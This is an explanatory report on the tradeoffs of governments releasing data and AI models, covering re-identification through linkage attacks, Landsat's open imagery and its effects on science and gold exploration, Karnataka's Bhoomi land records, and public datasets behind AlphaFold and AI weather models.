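# The safety tradeoffs of governments releasing data and models to accelerate AI research

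## What governments release and how released data can expose people

Government data release means giving people outside a public body access to information that the body holds. Public bodies gather most of it for other work, such as forecasting the weather, paying hospital bills or counting the population, and researchers then use it in ways that its collectors never planned. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for the US Congress, gives examples such as protecting bats that eat crop pests and deciding where to rebuild on coasts that flood. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also want this data, because they train models on large collections of examples, and some governments have begun to release trained models too. Releases can expose the people whom the data describe, or spread knowledge that helps someone build a weapon. The likelihood of such harm depends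 on the kind of data and on who is allowed to have it.

### What governments hold and how they share it

Environmental and scientific data, such as satellite images, temperature readings and protein structures, mostly do not describe individuals, so privacy seldom prevents their publication. Unit-record data have one record, or one linked history, for each person, such as a hospital stay, a census return or a genome. Researchers value them because they connect facts about the same person, such as a drug taken and a later illness, but this detail also makes the person recognisable. Statistical tables give only counts and averages, but a large enough set of them can reveal a good deal about the underlying records. Some agencies now apply differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what the agency publishes.

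Dual-use data serve legitimate research but could also help someone cause serious harm. Removing names does not reduce this risk, because the danger is in the content. A trained model is a file of numerical parameters that a computer has adjusted to fit its training data. The file contains no table of records, but it may retain particular records, which researchers call memorisation. A model has open weights if its developer publishes the parameters so that anyone can run and retrain it.

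Under open release, an agency publishes data for anyone to download and reuse, without checking who they are. Under controlled access, only approved people get the data, for approved purposes and under a signed agreement. Clifton, Malin and colleagues (2022), in *A Roadmap for Greater Public Use of Privacy-Sensitive Government Data*, describe the usual procedure, in which an investigator submits a request describing the research, may have to take training, and loses access after a fixed period unless the agency renews it. A secure research environment is a computing platform where approved users analyse data without taking the records away. Some users log in remotely, while others have to travel to a physical site, such as the US Census Bureau's research data centres. Staff may also inspect whatever a user wants to export, a step known as output checking, to stop individual records leaving.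 Agencies can arrange these options as access tiers, from open release to no outside access.

### The legal push for openness

Federal policy in the United States favours open release. In May 2013 an executive order made openness the default for government information, while requiring agencies to safeguard privacy, confidentiality and national security. *Open Data Policy*, the memorandum by Burwell, VanRoekel and colleagues implementing the order, told agencies to presume in favour of openness. It cited the examples of weather data and the Global Positioning System, which the government had made free decades earlier. Companies had since used them to build navigation systems, storm warnings and precision farming tools.

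The memorandum also warned about what it called the mosaic effect, in which a dataset that poses no risk of identifying anyone on its own may pose one when combined with other available information. Before releasing anything potentially sensitive, agencies had to consider other public data "in any medium and from any source". This requirement is demanding because no complete list of public data exists.

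Congress wrote the open-data default into law with the OPEN Government Data Act, Title II of the *Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018*, which was enacted in January 2019. The statutory text on GovInfo keeps the mosaic test among the criteria for withholding a dataset. Detailed guidance came six years later in *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (Young, 2025). It replaced the 2013 memorandum, kept the duty to look for mosaic effects, and added a tie-break for data that agencies may lawfully publish: "In case of doubt, openness should prevail." It also allowed agencies to prioritize data used to develop or test AI systems. For confidential statistics, the guidance directs researchers to an application process, so they may still be able to use files left out of the public catalogue.

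All this fits datasets better than models. Young's definition of a data asset covers structured material such as tables, image databases and map files, but does not obviously include trained models. The Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance* (2025) left Congress with the broader question of whether the guidance properly balances availability against the risks to privacy and security.

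### A linkage attack, step by step

De-identified data are personal data with names and other direct identifiers removed. Re-identification means working out whom a de-identified record describes. A linkage attack does this by matching the record with facts from another source. In the best-known case, in 1997, computer science graduate student Latanya Sweeney tested hospital data on Massachusetts state employees.

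1. The state's Group Insurance Commission had removed names and addresses from the file. It had left in birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code (the US postcode), next to diagnoses and procedures.
2. Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20. It held 54,805 names, with the same three facts for each voter.
3. She looked up William Weld, the state's governor, who lived in Cambridge. In the usual telling, six people on the list shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and one of those lived in the right ZIP code.
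4. She searched the hospital file for that combination and found a single record. The voter list supplied the name and the hospital file supplied the medical history.

In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, Sweeney recalled the mental arithmetic that had made her suspect that birth date, sex and ZIP code could identify people. Multiplying 365 days by two sexes and about 78 years of life gives 56,940 possible combinations of birth date and sex, but an average ZIP code has only about 25,000 people.

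The match was less certain than the story makes it seem. Cambridge had close to 100,000 residents and the voter list covered about 55% of them, so the record could have belonged to an unregistered man in the same ZIP code with Weld's birth date. *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) put the chance that no such man existed at 62% to 66%. That is probably too low, because the calculation counts all 150 to 175 men of Weld's age in the ZIP code, including registered men whom the voter list had already ruled out. If 35% of those 150 to 175 men were unregistered, which is the paper's rate for Cambridge adults, the chance is about 85%.

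It took news coverage as well as the list to confirm which record was Weld's. He had collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and reporters had published the hospital, the tests and the diagnosis of influenza, all of which an insurance record would show. Barth-Jones concludes that the attack worked because Weld was a public figure with a well-publicised illness, but newspapers also report ordinary people's hospital stays. Sweeney later paid $50 for Washington State's file of 648,384 hospital stays from 2011 and compared it with local news stories, most of them about road accidents and assaults. For 35 of 81 stories (43%) she found exactly one matching record, and an independent party confirmed every match. The state then restricted the detailed version to applicants who pass a review. Sweeney told Health Data Management, in *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*,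 that any unique combination of details found in both a named and a de-identified dataset is enough to identify someone, whether or not it includes birth dates.

### How many people are unique

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from 1990 census figures that birth date, sex and ZIP code were likely to single out 87% of Americans. People still quote this figure, but it is probably wrong. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, recalculated it as 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the gap without the details of Sweeney's method, but suspected it came from the 1990 census data, whose full count was not searchable by ZIP code.

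Most of the concern remains after the correction. For policy, it is more useful to know how fast the share of unique people falls as the facts become less precise. Golle found that 4.2% of Americans were unique with only the month and year of birth, and 0.2% with only the year. US health-privacy rules in force since 2003, under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), rely on this drop. Their standard de-identification method allows the year of birth and, in most places, the first three digits of the ZIP code. Barth-Jones cites a federal test in which experts with a commercial database correctly matched two of about 15,000 patients in data treated this way. Sweeney objects that an experiment of this sort repeated her old attack on data redacted to stop it and did not try other methods. The rules also did not bind states that published their own hospital data. Of the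 33 that shared such data, Sweeney counted three that met the HIPAA standard.

An invented town shows the arithmetic. It has 20,000 residents, and its hospital publishes a file with each patient's sex and full birth date. Over an 80-year span that makes 2 × 365 × 80 = 58,400 combinations. Suppose residents fall evenly across them. The chance that one particular neighbour has a different combination from yours is 1 − 1/58,400, and the chance that all 19,999 neighbours do is

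(1 − 1/58,400)^19,999 ≈ 0.71.

So about 71% of residents share their combination with nobody.

Now the ambulance service publishes a log. It has no names, sexes or birth dates, only an incident number and which of ten equally populous districts the ambulance went to. By itself the log identifies no one. But the hospital file contains the same incident numbers, so anyone can join the two and add a district to each ambulance patient's hospital record. There are now 584,000 possible combinations, and about 97% of residents have one that nobody else shares. Anyone with a list of residents' names, addresses and birth dates could therefore put names to most of the joined records. This is an example of the mosaic effect, in which combining datasets exposes people whom neither dataset names. Neither publisher could have found the problem by inspecting its own file.

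| Facts available about a resident | Possible combinations | Residents alone in theirs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex, year of birth | 160 | almost none |
| Sex, year of birth, district | 1,600 | almost none |
| Sex, full birth date | 58,400 | 71% |
| Sex, full birth date, district | 584,000 | 97% |

Publishing only the year of birth would have protected the town's residents even after the ambulance log came out. It would also have made the file less useful for any study that needs exact ages, and Barth-Jones warns that heavy-handed de-identification can destroy the correlations that medical research depends on. Real populations are also less evenly distributed than this town's. Among the roughly one thousand 20-year-old men in Weld's ZIP code, close to Harvard and MIT, only about 6% would have had a birth date that no one else in the group shared. Golle found that exposure rises rapidly after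 the age of 50, which matters for medical data because older people have more medical records.

### Unique, re-identified, harmed

Percentages like these measure how many people are unique in the data, not how many have been identified or harmed as a result.

A record is unique when nobody else in the relevant population has the same combination of facts. It is re-identified only when someone finds a source that links those facts to a name and makes the right match. Sweeney tested how often this could be done with volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who share their DNA for research. About 579 of them had disclosed their birth date, sex and ZIP code. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that Sweeney's team named 241 of them, or 42%, and that the project confirmed 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames. The 42% rate is well below the 63% one might expect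 from Golle's figure, and gaps in voter rolls and other public records are a likely reason. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*, called the work important but said it was not an indictment of de-identification. That seems fair for this case, because a careful publisher would now remove full birth dates and ZIP codes.

A match causes harm only if someone acts on it, for instance an employer who turns down an applicant because of an old diagnosis. Barth-Jones knows of very few cases, if any, in which a verified re-identification hurt someone. Sweeney found no reported privacy violations from state hospital databases, but most patients have never heard of these databases and would struggle to trace a lost job to one, so the lack of recorded cases is only weak reassurance. A wrong match can also cause harm, by attributing a stranger's diagnosis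 to somebody else.

### Irreversibility and added risk

An agency that releases data openly gives up control of the copies. Young's stated goal for open data is that anyone can get them at any time "without providing personal identification", and an open licence allows unlimited copying and redistribution. An agency that meets this goal has no list of who holds the file, and taking the file off its website does not remove the copies. The same is true of a model with open weights. Under controlled access, an agency can at least end a user's approval. In a secure research environment, it also keeps the records, although it cannot recall results that a user has already exported.

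The risk also changes over time. Burwell and colleagues noted that it depends on what other information is available and on the technology for identifying people, and Young told agencies to reassess it before each new release. But reassessment can't protect people in files that are already public, such as the hospital file that was reasonably safe until the ambulance log appeared. This is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of the rule that agencies should favour openness when in doubt. If an agency holds data back for a year, that year's research is lost, but the agency can still publish the data afterwards, whereas it has no way to hold back data it has already published.

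A release should be judged by its added risk, meaning how much more an attacker could learn or do with it than without it, given what is already public. Weld's birth date, ZIP code and influenza were already public, so printing them again would have exposed little. The hospital file added the parts of his medical record that no reporter had. Likewise, republishing a laboratory method that is in every textbook adds little hazard, though gathering scattered facts into one searchable file can add some. Public information lowers the added risk of a release when it already reveals the same things, but raises it when it supplies details needed to match a record to a person.

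## Landsat satellite images: who gained when the data became free

Landsat is a series of American satellites that have recorded images of the Earth's land surface since 1972. The images pose much less privacy risk than hospital files, so the main questions are whether opening the archive sped up research and who gained from it. Supporters of open release often argue that it helps newcomers, such as poorly funded universities and young companies. Landsat is some of the best evidence for that claim, though India's digital land records are some of the best-known evidence against it.

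### From $4,500 an image to nothing

The US government sold the first Landsat images at about $10 for a small negative and $50 for a large colour photograph. In 1985 it handed the programme to a private operator, and over the next decade users paid about $4,400 an image and could not share what they bought. The government took the programme back in 1995, cut the price and let scientists share images. In 2008 the US Geological Survey, which distributes the images, made them free.

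| Period | Typical price of an image | Could buyers share it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1972–1985 | $10 to $50 at launch | Yes |
| 1985–1995 | about $4,400 | No |
| From 1995 | $2,500 at first | Yes, between scientists |
| Since 2008 | Free | Yes |

Landsat images once sold for as much as $4,500, according to the Group on Earth Observations' *Driving innovation through Landsat's open data policy*. The Group explains that charging made little sense because most of the roughly $5 million in yearly sales was one public body paying another. After the images became free, daily downloads rose from 53 to more than 5,700. The Group also cites estimates of the yearly economic benefit, which range from $1.7 billion in the United States in 2011 to about $25 billion in a 2024 study.

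These figures probably overstate the benefit of free access. Because downloads are free, one team may take thousands of images and use few. The benefit estimates also seem to cover all uses of Landsat data, including those people would have paid for, and the Group campaigns for open data. Still, the estimates exceed the lost revenue by so much that the decision would look right even if they were badly wrong.

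The Group's example of water mapping in Australia shows more clearly what free images made possible. The project analysed 300,000 images, which would have cost $750 million at the 1995 price. Few organisations would have paid that, so analysing the whole archive by computer had barely been done before the images became free. Training an AI model on satellite images is a similar kind of work. Other space agencies copied the policy, as did Europe's Copernicus programme, according to *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy*.

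### What cheaper images did for science

The most careful study of the effect on research examines the 1995 change, when images became cheaper but not free. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, collected about 24,000 publications up to 2005 that mentioned Landsat, by more than 34,000 authors. They used place names in the titles and abstracts to match the papers to almost 3,000 study locations. Landsat research had stalled during the decade of private operation and grew quickly after 1995, while environmental science in general did not follow this pattern.

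Research could have grown after 1995 for many reasons, so the researchers needed a comparison group. They divided the world's land into blocks about 115 miles across, the size of one image. By 1985, clouds and technical faults had left some blocks with many clear images and others with few. If price and sharing rules had been holding research back, relaxing them should have helped most where there were many images to buy. The researchers therefore measured how much more research grew after 1995 on well-covered blocks than on poorly covered ones. They compared each block with its own past so that places scientists had always favoured would not distort the result.

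Publications about well-covered blocks roughly tripled relative to the others, and highly cited publications rose sixfold. The sixfold rise was from a tiny base, since the average block had about one highly cited paper every 500 years. The chance that a block had any publication in a given year rose by about half. The pattern held when the researchers excluded China, where scientific output was already booming, and when they compared Landsat papers with 50,000 other papers in earth and environmental science.

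It's hard to tell how much of this came from the lower price. A study of three places at two dates needed six images, which cost $26,400 before the change and $15,000 after it. That was still a lot for a small department, and Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that permission to share may have mattered more. An agency that cuts its fees but still bans sharing might therefore see much less benefit.

Most of the growth came from outside the world's top 50 universities and outside rich countries. The study also compared papers by established users with papers by newcomers, who had not published with Landsat data in the private decade.

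| After 1995 | Newcomers | Established users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Places studied for the first time | 3,982 | 1,965 |
| New words per abstract, a rough sign of new topics | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Journals new to Landsat research | 1,275 | 486 |

Newcomers published more papers, which explains part of the gap, but each of their papers was still 15% more likely to introduce a new location. They also tended to work closer to the places they studied. For new locations outside the United States, the average distance between author and site was 3,196 km. It would have been an estimated 5,799 km if established users had done the work. One Chinese team used the images to study a freshwater snail that spreads disease in Sichuan, a subject that Western scientists might have ignored.

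The evidence on who gained is weaker than the evidence on the amount of research. The researchers call their figures on new places descriptive, not causal. A doctoral student at a rich university counts as a newcomer. A joint paper by American and Kenyan scientists counts towards Kenya, the poorer country, so some of the growth in research from poorer countries may come from rich laboratories finding local partners. The ranking of universities, however, tends to understate gains outside the top 50, because a paper needed only one author from a top-50 university to count in the top group.

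### Gold: more for small firms, most for large ones

Nagaraj (2022), in *The Private Impact of Public Data*, studied the same question for business, using gold exploration. Landsat images can show long faults in the Earth's crust, and ore often lies near them. NASA intended its first Landsat satellites to photograph all land, but onboard tape recorders failed and clouds spoiled many images. Some blocks of land got a clear image in 1972 and others only years later, for reasons unrelated to gold. Nagaraj compared blocks that already had an image with blocks that did not yet have one, using a database of 740 major gold discoveries between 1950 and 1990. An earlier version of the study, *The Private Impact of Public Maps* (Nagaraj, 2015), describes the method in detail.

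Mapping nearly doubled the rate of significant discoveries. In the 2015 version, the average chance of a discovery in a given block and year was 0.19%, and mapping added about 0.16 percentage points. The increase appeared after about seven years, roughly as long as exploration usually takes, which makes it more likely that the images caused it. A second method used only how cloudy each region usually is and gave a far larger effect. Nagaraj acknowledges that this method may be unsuitable, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

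New entrants' share of discoveries rose from about 10% to 25%. These entrants were small exploration companies funded by investors, while most established firms had income from working mines. Established firms still made about three-quarters of the additional discoveries. Free or cheap data can reduce established firms' share of output while giving them most of the increase, so people who disagree about who benefits from open data are sometimes using different measures.

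The images were a trivial part of the cost of finding gold. Early prospecting cost about $2 million a year per project, and building a mine could cost $1.5 billion. Small firms still gained, probably because they relied on public information while large firms could pay for their own aerial surveys, and because investors were willing to fund their drilling.

Who gained depended heavily on local institutions. In places that mining executives rated in the top third for legal and political climate, small firms gained proportionally much more than established ones. In the bottom third, established firms gained a little and small firms seem to have made fewer discoveries than before. Nagaraj calls this puzzling and suggests that small firms moved their search to safer countries. The ratings date from 2014, long after the discoveries, so they are at best a rough guide to conditions at the time.

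### Land records in Karnataka

The usual counterexample is Bhoomi ("land"), a project that the Indian state of Karnataka launched in 2000. It computerised the 20 million records of ownership, tenancy and crops that 9,000 village accountants had kept by hand for 6.7 million farmers. In *Bhoomi*, Chawla, then the state's secretary for e-governance, argued that open records would let citizens challenge arbitrary decisions and would leave junior officials less discretion. Farmers could print a record at a kiosk for 15 rupees. Anyone who knew a plot's survey number could easily look up its record, though the data was not released in bulk.

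Researchers in Bangalore reported that better-off people made the most use of the land records. Michael Gurstein's essay on "empowering the empowered", which Clift's mailing-list post *Gurstein* (2010) quotes at length, summarises fieldwork by Solomon Benjamin and colleagues. Companies and wealthier people paid lawyers and surveyors to search the records for gaps in title, mistakes and people to bribe, and then took land from poorer holders. Raman, in *The Rhetoric and Reality of Transparency*, describes property developers as a dominant group of users. They used the records, along with money, physical force and knowledge of family crises, to make owners sell.

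A change in the law did separate damage to poor landholders. After Bhoomi, courts accepted only the digital record as proof of a claim, but many of these landholders relied on other papers, such as an agreement signed in front of village elders. The project also reduced more than 1,500 types of tenure to 256, according to LSE's *Property and politics in globalising Bangalore* (2013). Critics cited in *Data Justice Stories* (2022) say this kind of system disenfranchised Dalits, the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, whose claims official records often leave out. But such a system would have hurt them even if only the land office could see the database, so Bhoomi is weaker evidence against openness than the critics sometimes suggest.

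The evidence is also mostly interviews and observation. It shows convincingly how people could lose land, but not how much land changed hands because of the records. Raman accepts that developers could get such information before, and that the state also evicted poor people then.

Defenders of open records have a reasonable reply. Downes, answering Gurstein, argued that closed paper records can't be helping the poor, because people need more money to use data that is less open. *Information and communication technology initiatives for knowledge sharing in agriculture* (2022) cites a survey in which 66% of farmers used the kiosks without help, and a World Bank estimate that farmers saved about a billion rupees. The Communication Initiative describes a 2002 field study in Gulbarga district that found many benefits. Some complaints may also be out of date, since *The Ground Reality* (Sukumaran,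 2025) reports that 67% of record updates are now automatic. None of this rebuts the critics, because millions of farmers could each have saved a little time and money while a smaller number near Bangalore lost their land.

Studies of other Indian schemes give firmer numbers. The World Bank's *Benefits of Land Registry Digitization* describes a study of neighbouring Andhra Pradesh, where 387 registry offices switched to computers between 1999 and 2005. Bank lending rose by 10.5% in fully urban areas and did not change in rural ones. Registered land sales did not rise, which is mild evidence against a rush of forced sales, although that figure would not include evictions. *Unlocking property rights through SVAMITVA* (2026) found that lending rose by 23% in districts where a national scheme gave villagers formal property records, and by more for borrowers from disadvantaged groups. This suggests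 that poor people can gain when the state first records what they own.

### What newcomers need besides the data

Who gains from free data depends largely on whether its users are competing for the same thing. Two teams can study the same forest without either losing. When people claimed the same plot of land, however, the stronger claimant could use the Bhoomi land records to find where the other's claim was weak. Gold exploration falls between these cases, because firms compete for deposits but satellite images don't reveal which landowners have faulty titles.

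Newcomers also need skills, equipment and money. Gurstein listed the cost of internet access, the language of the data and training in how to interpret it. *Open government data study* examined India when about 7% of its people had internet access, and concluded that putting raw data online "will not suffice". Access has since spread, but other barriers remain. In *Experts and end users discuss best practices and obstacles for deploying PM2.5*, a workshop report on air-pollution sensors, most participants named a lack of technical knowledge or computing capacity as the main barrier to using satellite data. Scientists in wealthy countries still did most of the research that combined sensor and satellite data, even when it concerned poorer countries. *Current challenges and future of agricultural genomes to phenomes in the USA* lists similar barriers to using crop data.

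### Why Landsat was safe to release, and what may not apply to AI

Releasing Landsat images exposed almost nobody. In the main colour bands, each pixel covers a square 30 metres across, so a house is about one pixel and a person is invisible. Nagaraj calls the early images coarse, while Rufin, Meyfroidt and Akinyemi (2025) describe open archives such as Landsat and Copernicus as medium to high resolution, but neither archive can show a face. The images also record forests, crops and rock, with no names attached. Some mosaic risk remains, because someone could combine the images with the names in a land register to show that a particular owner had cleared a wood.

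We can therefore infer little from the safety of Landsat about the safety of releasing sharper images or records of people. The findings on newcomers also may not apply to AI training, because both studies by Nagaraj and co-workers end by 2005 and neither covers machine learning. For a scientist in the 1990s, the images could be the largest expense, so a lower price removed the main obstacle. Developers of large AI models also have to pay for a lot of computing power, which free data doesn't provide. Only a few organisations can afford to train a large model on an entire archive, as some have done with public weather records.

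The gold study suggests that this argument has limits. Small exploration firms gained from cheap images because they could raise the money for drilling, which cost far more. A small AI company with willing investors might do the same, and a university group can adapt an existing model to local crops with far less computing than training one from scratch. Open release at least gives every rival the same files, whereas access to police video in China has favoured government contractors. But an agency that wants newcomers to train large models will probably have to offer them computing time as well as data.

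## Weather records and protein structures: public data that trained leading AI models

Governments paid for the data used to train some of the best-known AI models in science, and released it for free. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on a public collection of protein structures. Google, Huawei and other companies trained weather models on ERA5, a European reconstruction of past weather. Neither dataset describes private individuals, so the dispute is mostly about whether taxpayers got a fair return when wealthy companies used the data.

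### Protein structures and AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids, but they need laboratory experiments to measure the shape. RCSB PDB's *Impact*, a page by the American partner in the Protein Data Bank archive, assumes an average cost of $100,000 per structure.

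The Protein Data Bank stores the results as lists of atoms and their positions. It began in 1971 as a collaboration between a crystallography centre in Cambridge, England, and Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, according to Sandwalk's *The success of protein structure prediction software depended on the solved structures* (2024). It has since grown from seven structures to more than 230,000. The US government has funded it for over five decades, according to Rutgers' *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed*, and American, European and Asian partners manage it together.

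DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on these structures. The model received a protein's amino-acid chain, along with similar chains from other species, and predicted the positions of the protein's atoms. The training software then compared the prediction with the measured structure and adjusted the model's parameters to reduce the error. The finished model could predict shapes that nobody had measured. Biologists had looked for an accurate and convenient way to do this for over 50 years, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*.

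Academic users gained a great deal. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code and parameters, and worked with a European public institute to put more than 200 million predicted structures online for free. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) links 550,000 publications and almost two million researchers to AlphaFold 2. That count includes indirect links, so the study's estimate that 218,000 articles used elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods is a better guide to actual use. The study measures association, and some of those projects would surely have gone ahead with other tools. The public archive also benefited. *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)* reports that the archive's American website now offers a million computed structures alongside the measured ones.

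DeepMind put tighter terms on AlphaFold 3, announced in May 2024. This version also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, which makes it more useful for designing drugs. At first, outsiders could use it only through a website that limited daily use and barred commercial work. Six months later DeepMind published the code, but it gives the parameters only to academics who apply and agree not to use them commercially. These terms are close to controlled access, but the ban on commercial use protects a business rather than the public, since DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs, designs drugs with this technology.

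Rivals could still use the archive. Understanding AI reports that large drug companies have come to support open-source protein models. Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, used its own model to produce an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures, according to Lab Manager's *How a New Protein-Folding AI Generates Over One Billion Structures for Research*.

### ERA5 and the weather models

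Weather stations, balloons and satellites measure the atmosphere unevenly, and their records have gaps. Meteorologists fill these gaps with a reanalysis, in which they run a physics-based weather model over past decades and correct it at each step with the observations made at the time. This produces hourly estimates of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity across the globe. ERA5 is the fifth reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that European states fund. The European Union's Copernicus programme paid for much of the work.

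ERA5 suits machine learning because every state of the atmosphere comes with a record of what followed. Google's GraphCast takes the weather now and six hours ago and predicts the weather six hours ahead. Its developers adjusted about 37 million parameters until the predictions came close to ERA5. To forecast ten days ahead, the model takes 40 of these steps, using its earlier predictions as input. Huawei, Microsoft and NVIDIA also trained weather models on ERA5, including Huawei's Pangu-Weather. ECMWF runs models from all four companies every day to compare them with its own.

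Most of these models still depend on public agencies after training. A forecast has to start from an estimate of current weather, which agencies produce by combining new observations with a physics-based model. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that models that work directly from observations are only beginning to emerge.

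### Are the AI forecasts better?

The best AI model now predicts hurricane paths more accurately than the physics-based models. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts from the 2025 season for the US National Hurricane Center in *Forecast Verification Report*. In the Atlantic, Google DeepMind's model slightly beat the centre's official forecasts of storm position up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it beat them from two to five days ahead. The main American physics-based model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), was among the weakest for Atlantic storm tracks.

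The lead was smaller for wind strength. DeepMind's model roughly matched the official forecasts in the Atlantic, but physics-based regional models did better in the eastern Pacific for forecasts more than two days ahead. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that the model led all other public guidance on storm tracks in 2026, up to 6 September.

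Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes the gain as an extra day of warning, meaning its three-day forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Cangialosi and Martinez also co-authored Google's research paper, so the official scores don't come from complete outsiders. This probably matters little, because a track error is just the distance between a storm's predicted and actual positions.

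The evidence on extreme heat is less clear. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three AI models with ECMWF's physics-based model on the records set in 2022. The physics-based model tended to do better when they scored only cases where a record was broken, but the AI models generally did better on scores that also penalise false alarms.

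The models' training explains much of this. Suppose there is a 10% chance of 40°C tomorrow and a 90% chance of 30°C. A model trained to minimise its average squared error will forecast 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 30 = 31°C, which is a sensible average but doesn't show that a heatwave is possible. A physics-based model simulates one possible day, so it sometimes forecasts 40°C, and it appears very accurate if the scoring leaves out the days when that forecast was wrong.

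A fairer test compares ensembles, which are sets of many forecasts that show the range of possible weather. Wessel and colleagues did this for 2022 and found that between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were above every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to between 9% and 16%, but WeatherNext 2 still beat the corrected forecasts on scores that count both misses and false alarms. An older Google model did worse than the physics-based ensemble over parts of Central Africa and South America, so some places gained less than average.

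AI forecasts also take far less computing and energy to run. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) put three AI systems into use in December 2025. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that the basic one produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes with 0.3% of the computing that the GFS needs. The ensemble version needs 9% of the computing that its physics-based counterpart does. *Simplifying AI for weather forecasting with the European Weather Cloud* (Abellan, 2025) reports energy savings of up to a thousandfold for ECMWF's AI ensemble.

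These figures cover running the AI models but not producing ERA5 or running the physics-based systems that supply the starting conditions, so they don't show that a weather service could operate with 0.3% of its computers. NOAA gets its best results from a combined ensemble, half AI and half physics-based, because the two kinds of model make different errors. The first version of its basic AI model was worse than the GFS at predicting storm strength, though the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) announced an upgrade in July that improves those predictions.

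### What the public agencies now release

ECMWF used to charge for much of its data. Since 1 October 2025, it has licensed all its real-time forecasts for any use, including commercial use, as long as the user gives credit. The data are free, but ECMWF's *Open Data Roadmap* keeps the option of charging for delivery of some of them because the files are very large.

ECMWF's own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), began operating in February 2025. ECMWF publishes the weights under a permissive licence, along with Anemoi (the software for building such models) and a version of ERA5 that is ready for training. It trained the ensemble version of May 2026 on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022 and then on more recent analyses, according to its release notes, *AIFS ENS v2*. Training took about a week on 32 specialised processors, which a well-funded university could afford.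 A small part of the later training data is not public, so outsiders can run and retrain the model but can't reproduce it exactly. In March 2026 ECMWF also released a physics-based model as open-source software (*OpenIFS model now available for all under open-source Apache 2.0 licence*, 2026).

NOAA's *What is Project EAGLE?* explains that the agency publishes forecasts, code and weights from its AI programme. NOAA began with GraphCast, which Google had trained on ERA5, and trained it further on American data. According to the Registry of Open Data on AWS's *NOAA GraphCast Global Forecast System (GFS)*, forecasts from an experimental version are free for any purpose, but the weights carry a licence that bars commercial use because they derive from Google's. An American company therefore could not build a product on NOAA's model, even though European taxpayers paid for the ERA5 data behind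 it. NOAA has since begun training newer versions directly on ERA5 with Anemoi, which should free them from such terms.

Most users seem to want the forecasts more than the models. On its first full day of operation, AIFS sent 130 gigabytes of forecast data to 46 sites around the world. Open-Meteo's *ECMWF transitions to open data* (2025) describes how the weather-data service now passes on ECMWF's physics-based forecasts at full resolution. By contrast, the weights of the new AIFS ensemble had 1,702 downloads in a month. Forecasters from more than 100 countries attended ECMWF's webinars on using AI forecasts, but only users affiliated with the weather services of its member and co-operating states can use its processors. Newcomers elsewhere, who gained much from free Landsat images, have to find their own processors.

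### Why openly released weather models cause little trouble

Government bodies released AIFS and NOAA's AI models with open weights, and little misuse of them is known. Misuse by anonymous downloaders is hard to detect, so what the models contain and can do is better evidence of how risky they are.

The training data describe air, sea and land, so they contain no individuals to re-identify, and a linkage attack would gain almost nothing. If a model has memorised part of ERA5, an attacker who recovers it learns what the weather was like on some past day, which anyone can already look up.

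Each model also does only one thing. Retraining a weather model normally produces another weather model, whereas a general-purpose language model can help with many tasks its developer never intended. A forecast could help someone plan a military operation or trade electricity, but free forecasts of similar quality already exist. Publishing the weights therefore adds little risk, and withholding them would achieve little while ERA5 and the training software are public.

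The remaining danger is that people trust a wrong forecast. Weather agencies can manage this better than most publishers of AI models because they find out within days whether a forecast was right, and they still issue the official warnings. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says experts must keep checking the models' output because none of the models is perfect.

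AlphaFold 2 shares most of these features, though some biological data could help someone make a weapon and needs separate treatment. An agency should be cautious about using the good record of weather models to justify releasing a model trained on health records, because such a model could memorise private information.

### Did the public subsidise private models?

The public contribution was large. A 2017 analysis at Rutgers University estimated that replicating the Protein Data Bank would cost $12 billion. RCSB PDB now puts the cost above $20 billion, based on more than 200,000 structures at $100,000 each, and another RCSB PDB summary gives more than $23 billion. These figures estimate the cost of repeating the experiments, not the archive's budget. Most of the scientists involved were studying particular proteins and would have done the work whether or not AI companies wanted it. No comparable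 estimate for ERA5 seems to be public.

Critics object that companies can turn this investment into private products. In *Data Deficits*, alexwasburne warns that the United States may not get the full value of the biological data it pays for, using AlphaFold as the main example. IFP, a think tank that studies science policy, points out that companies already have more computing power and money than federal laboratories. It wants partnerships in which public scientists learn from companies and use their resources, because "simply giving funds, data, or scientific expertise to industry" could leave public scientists behind.

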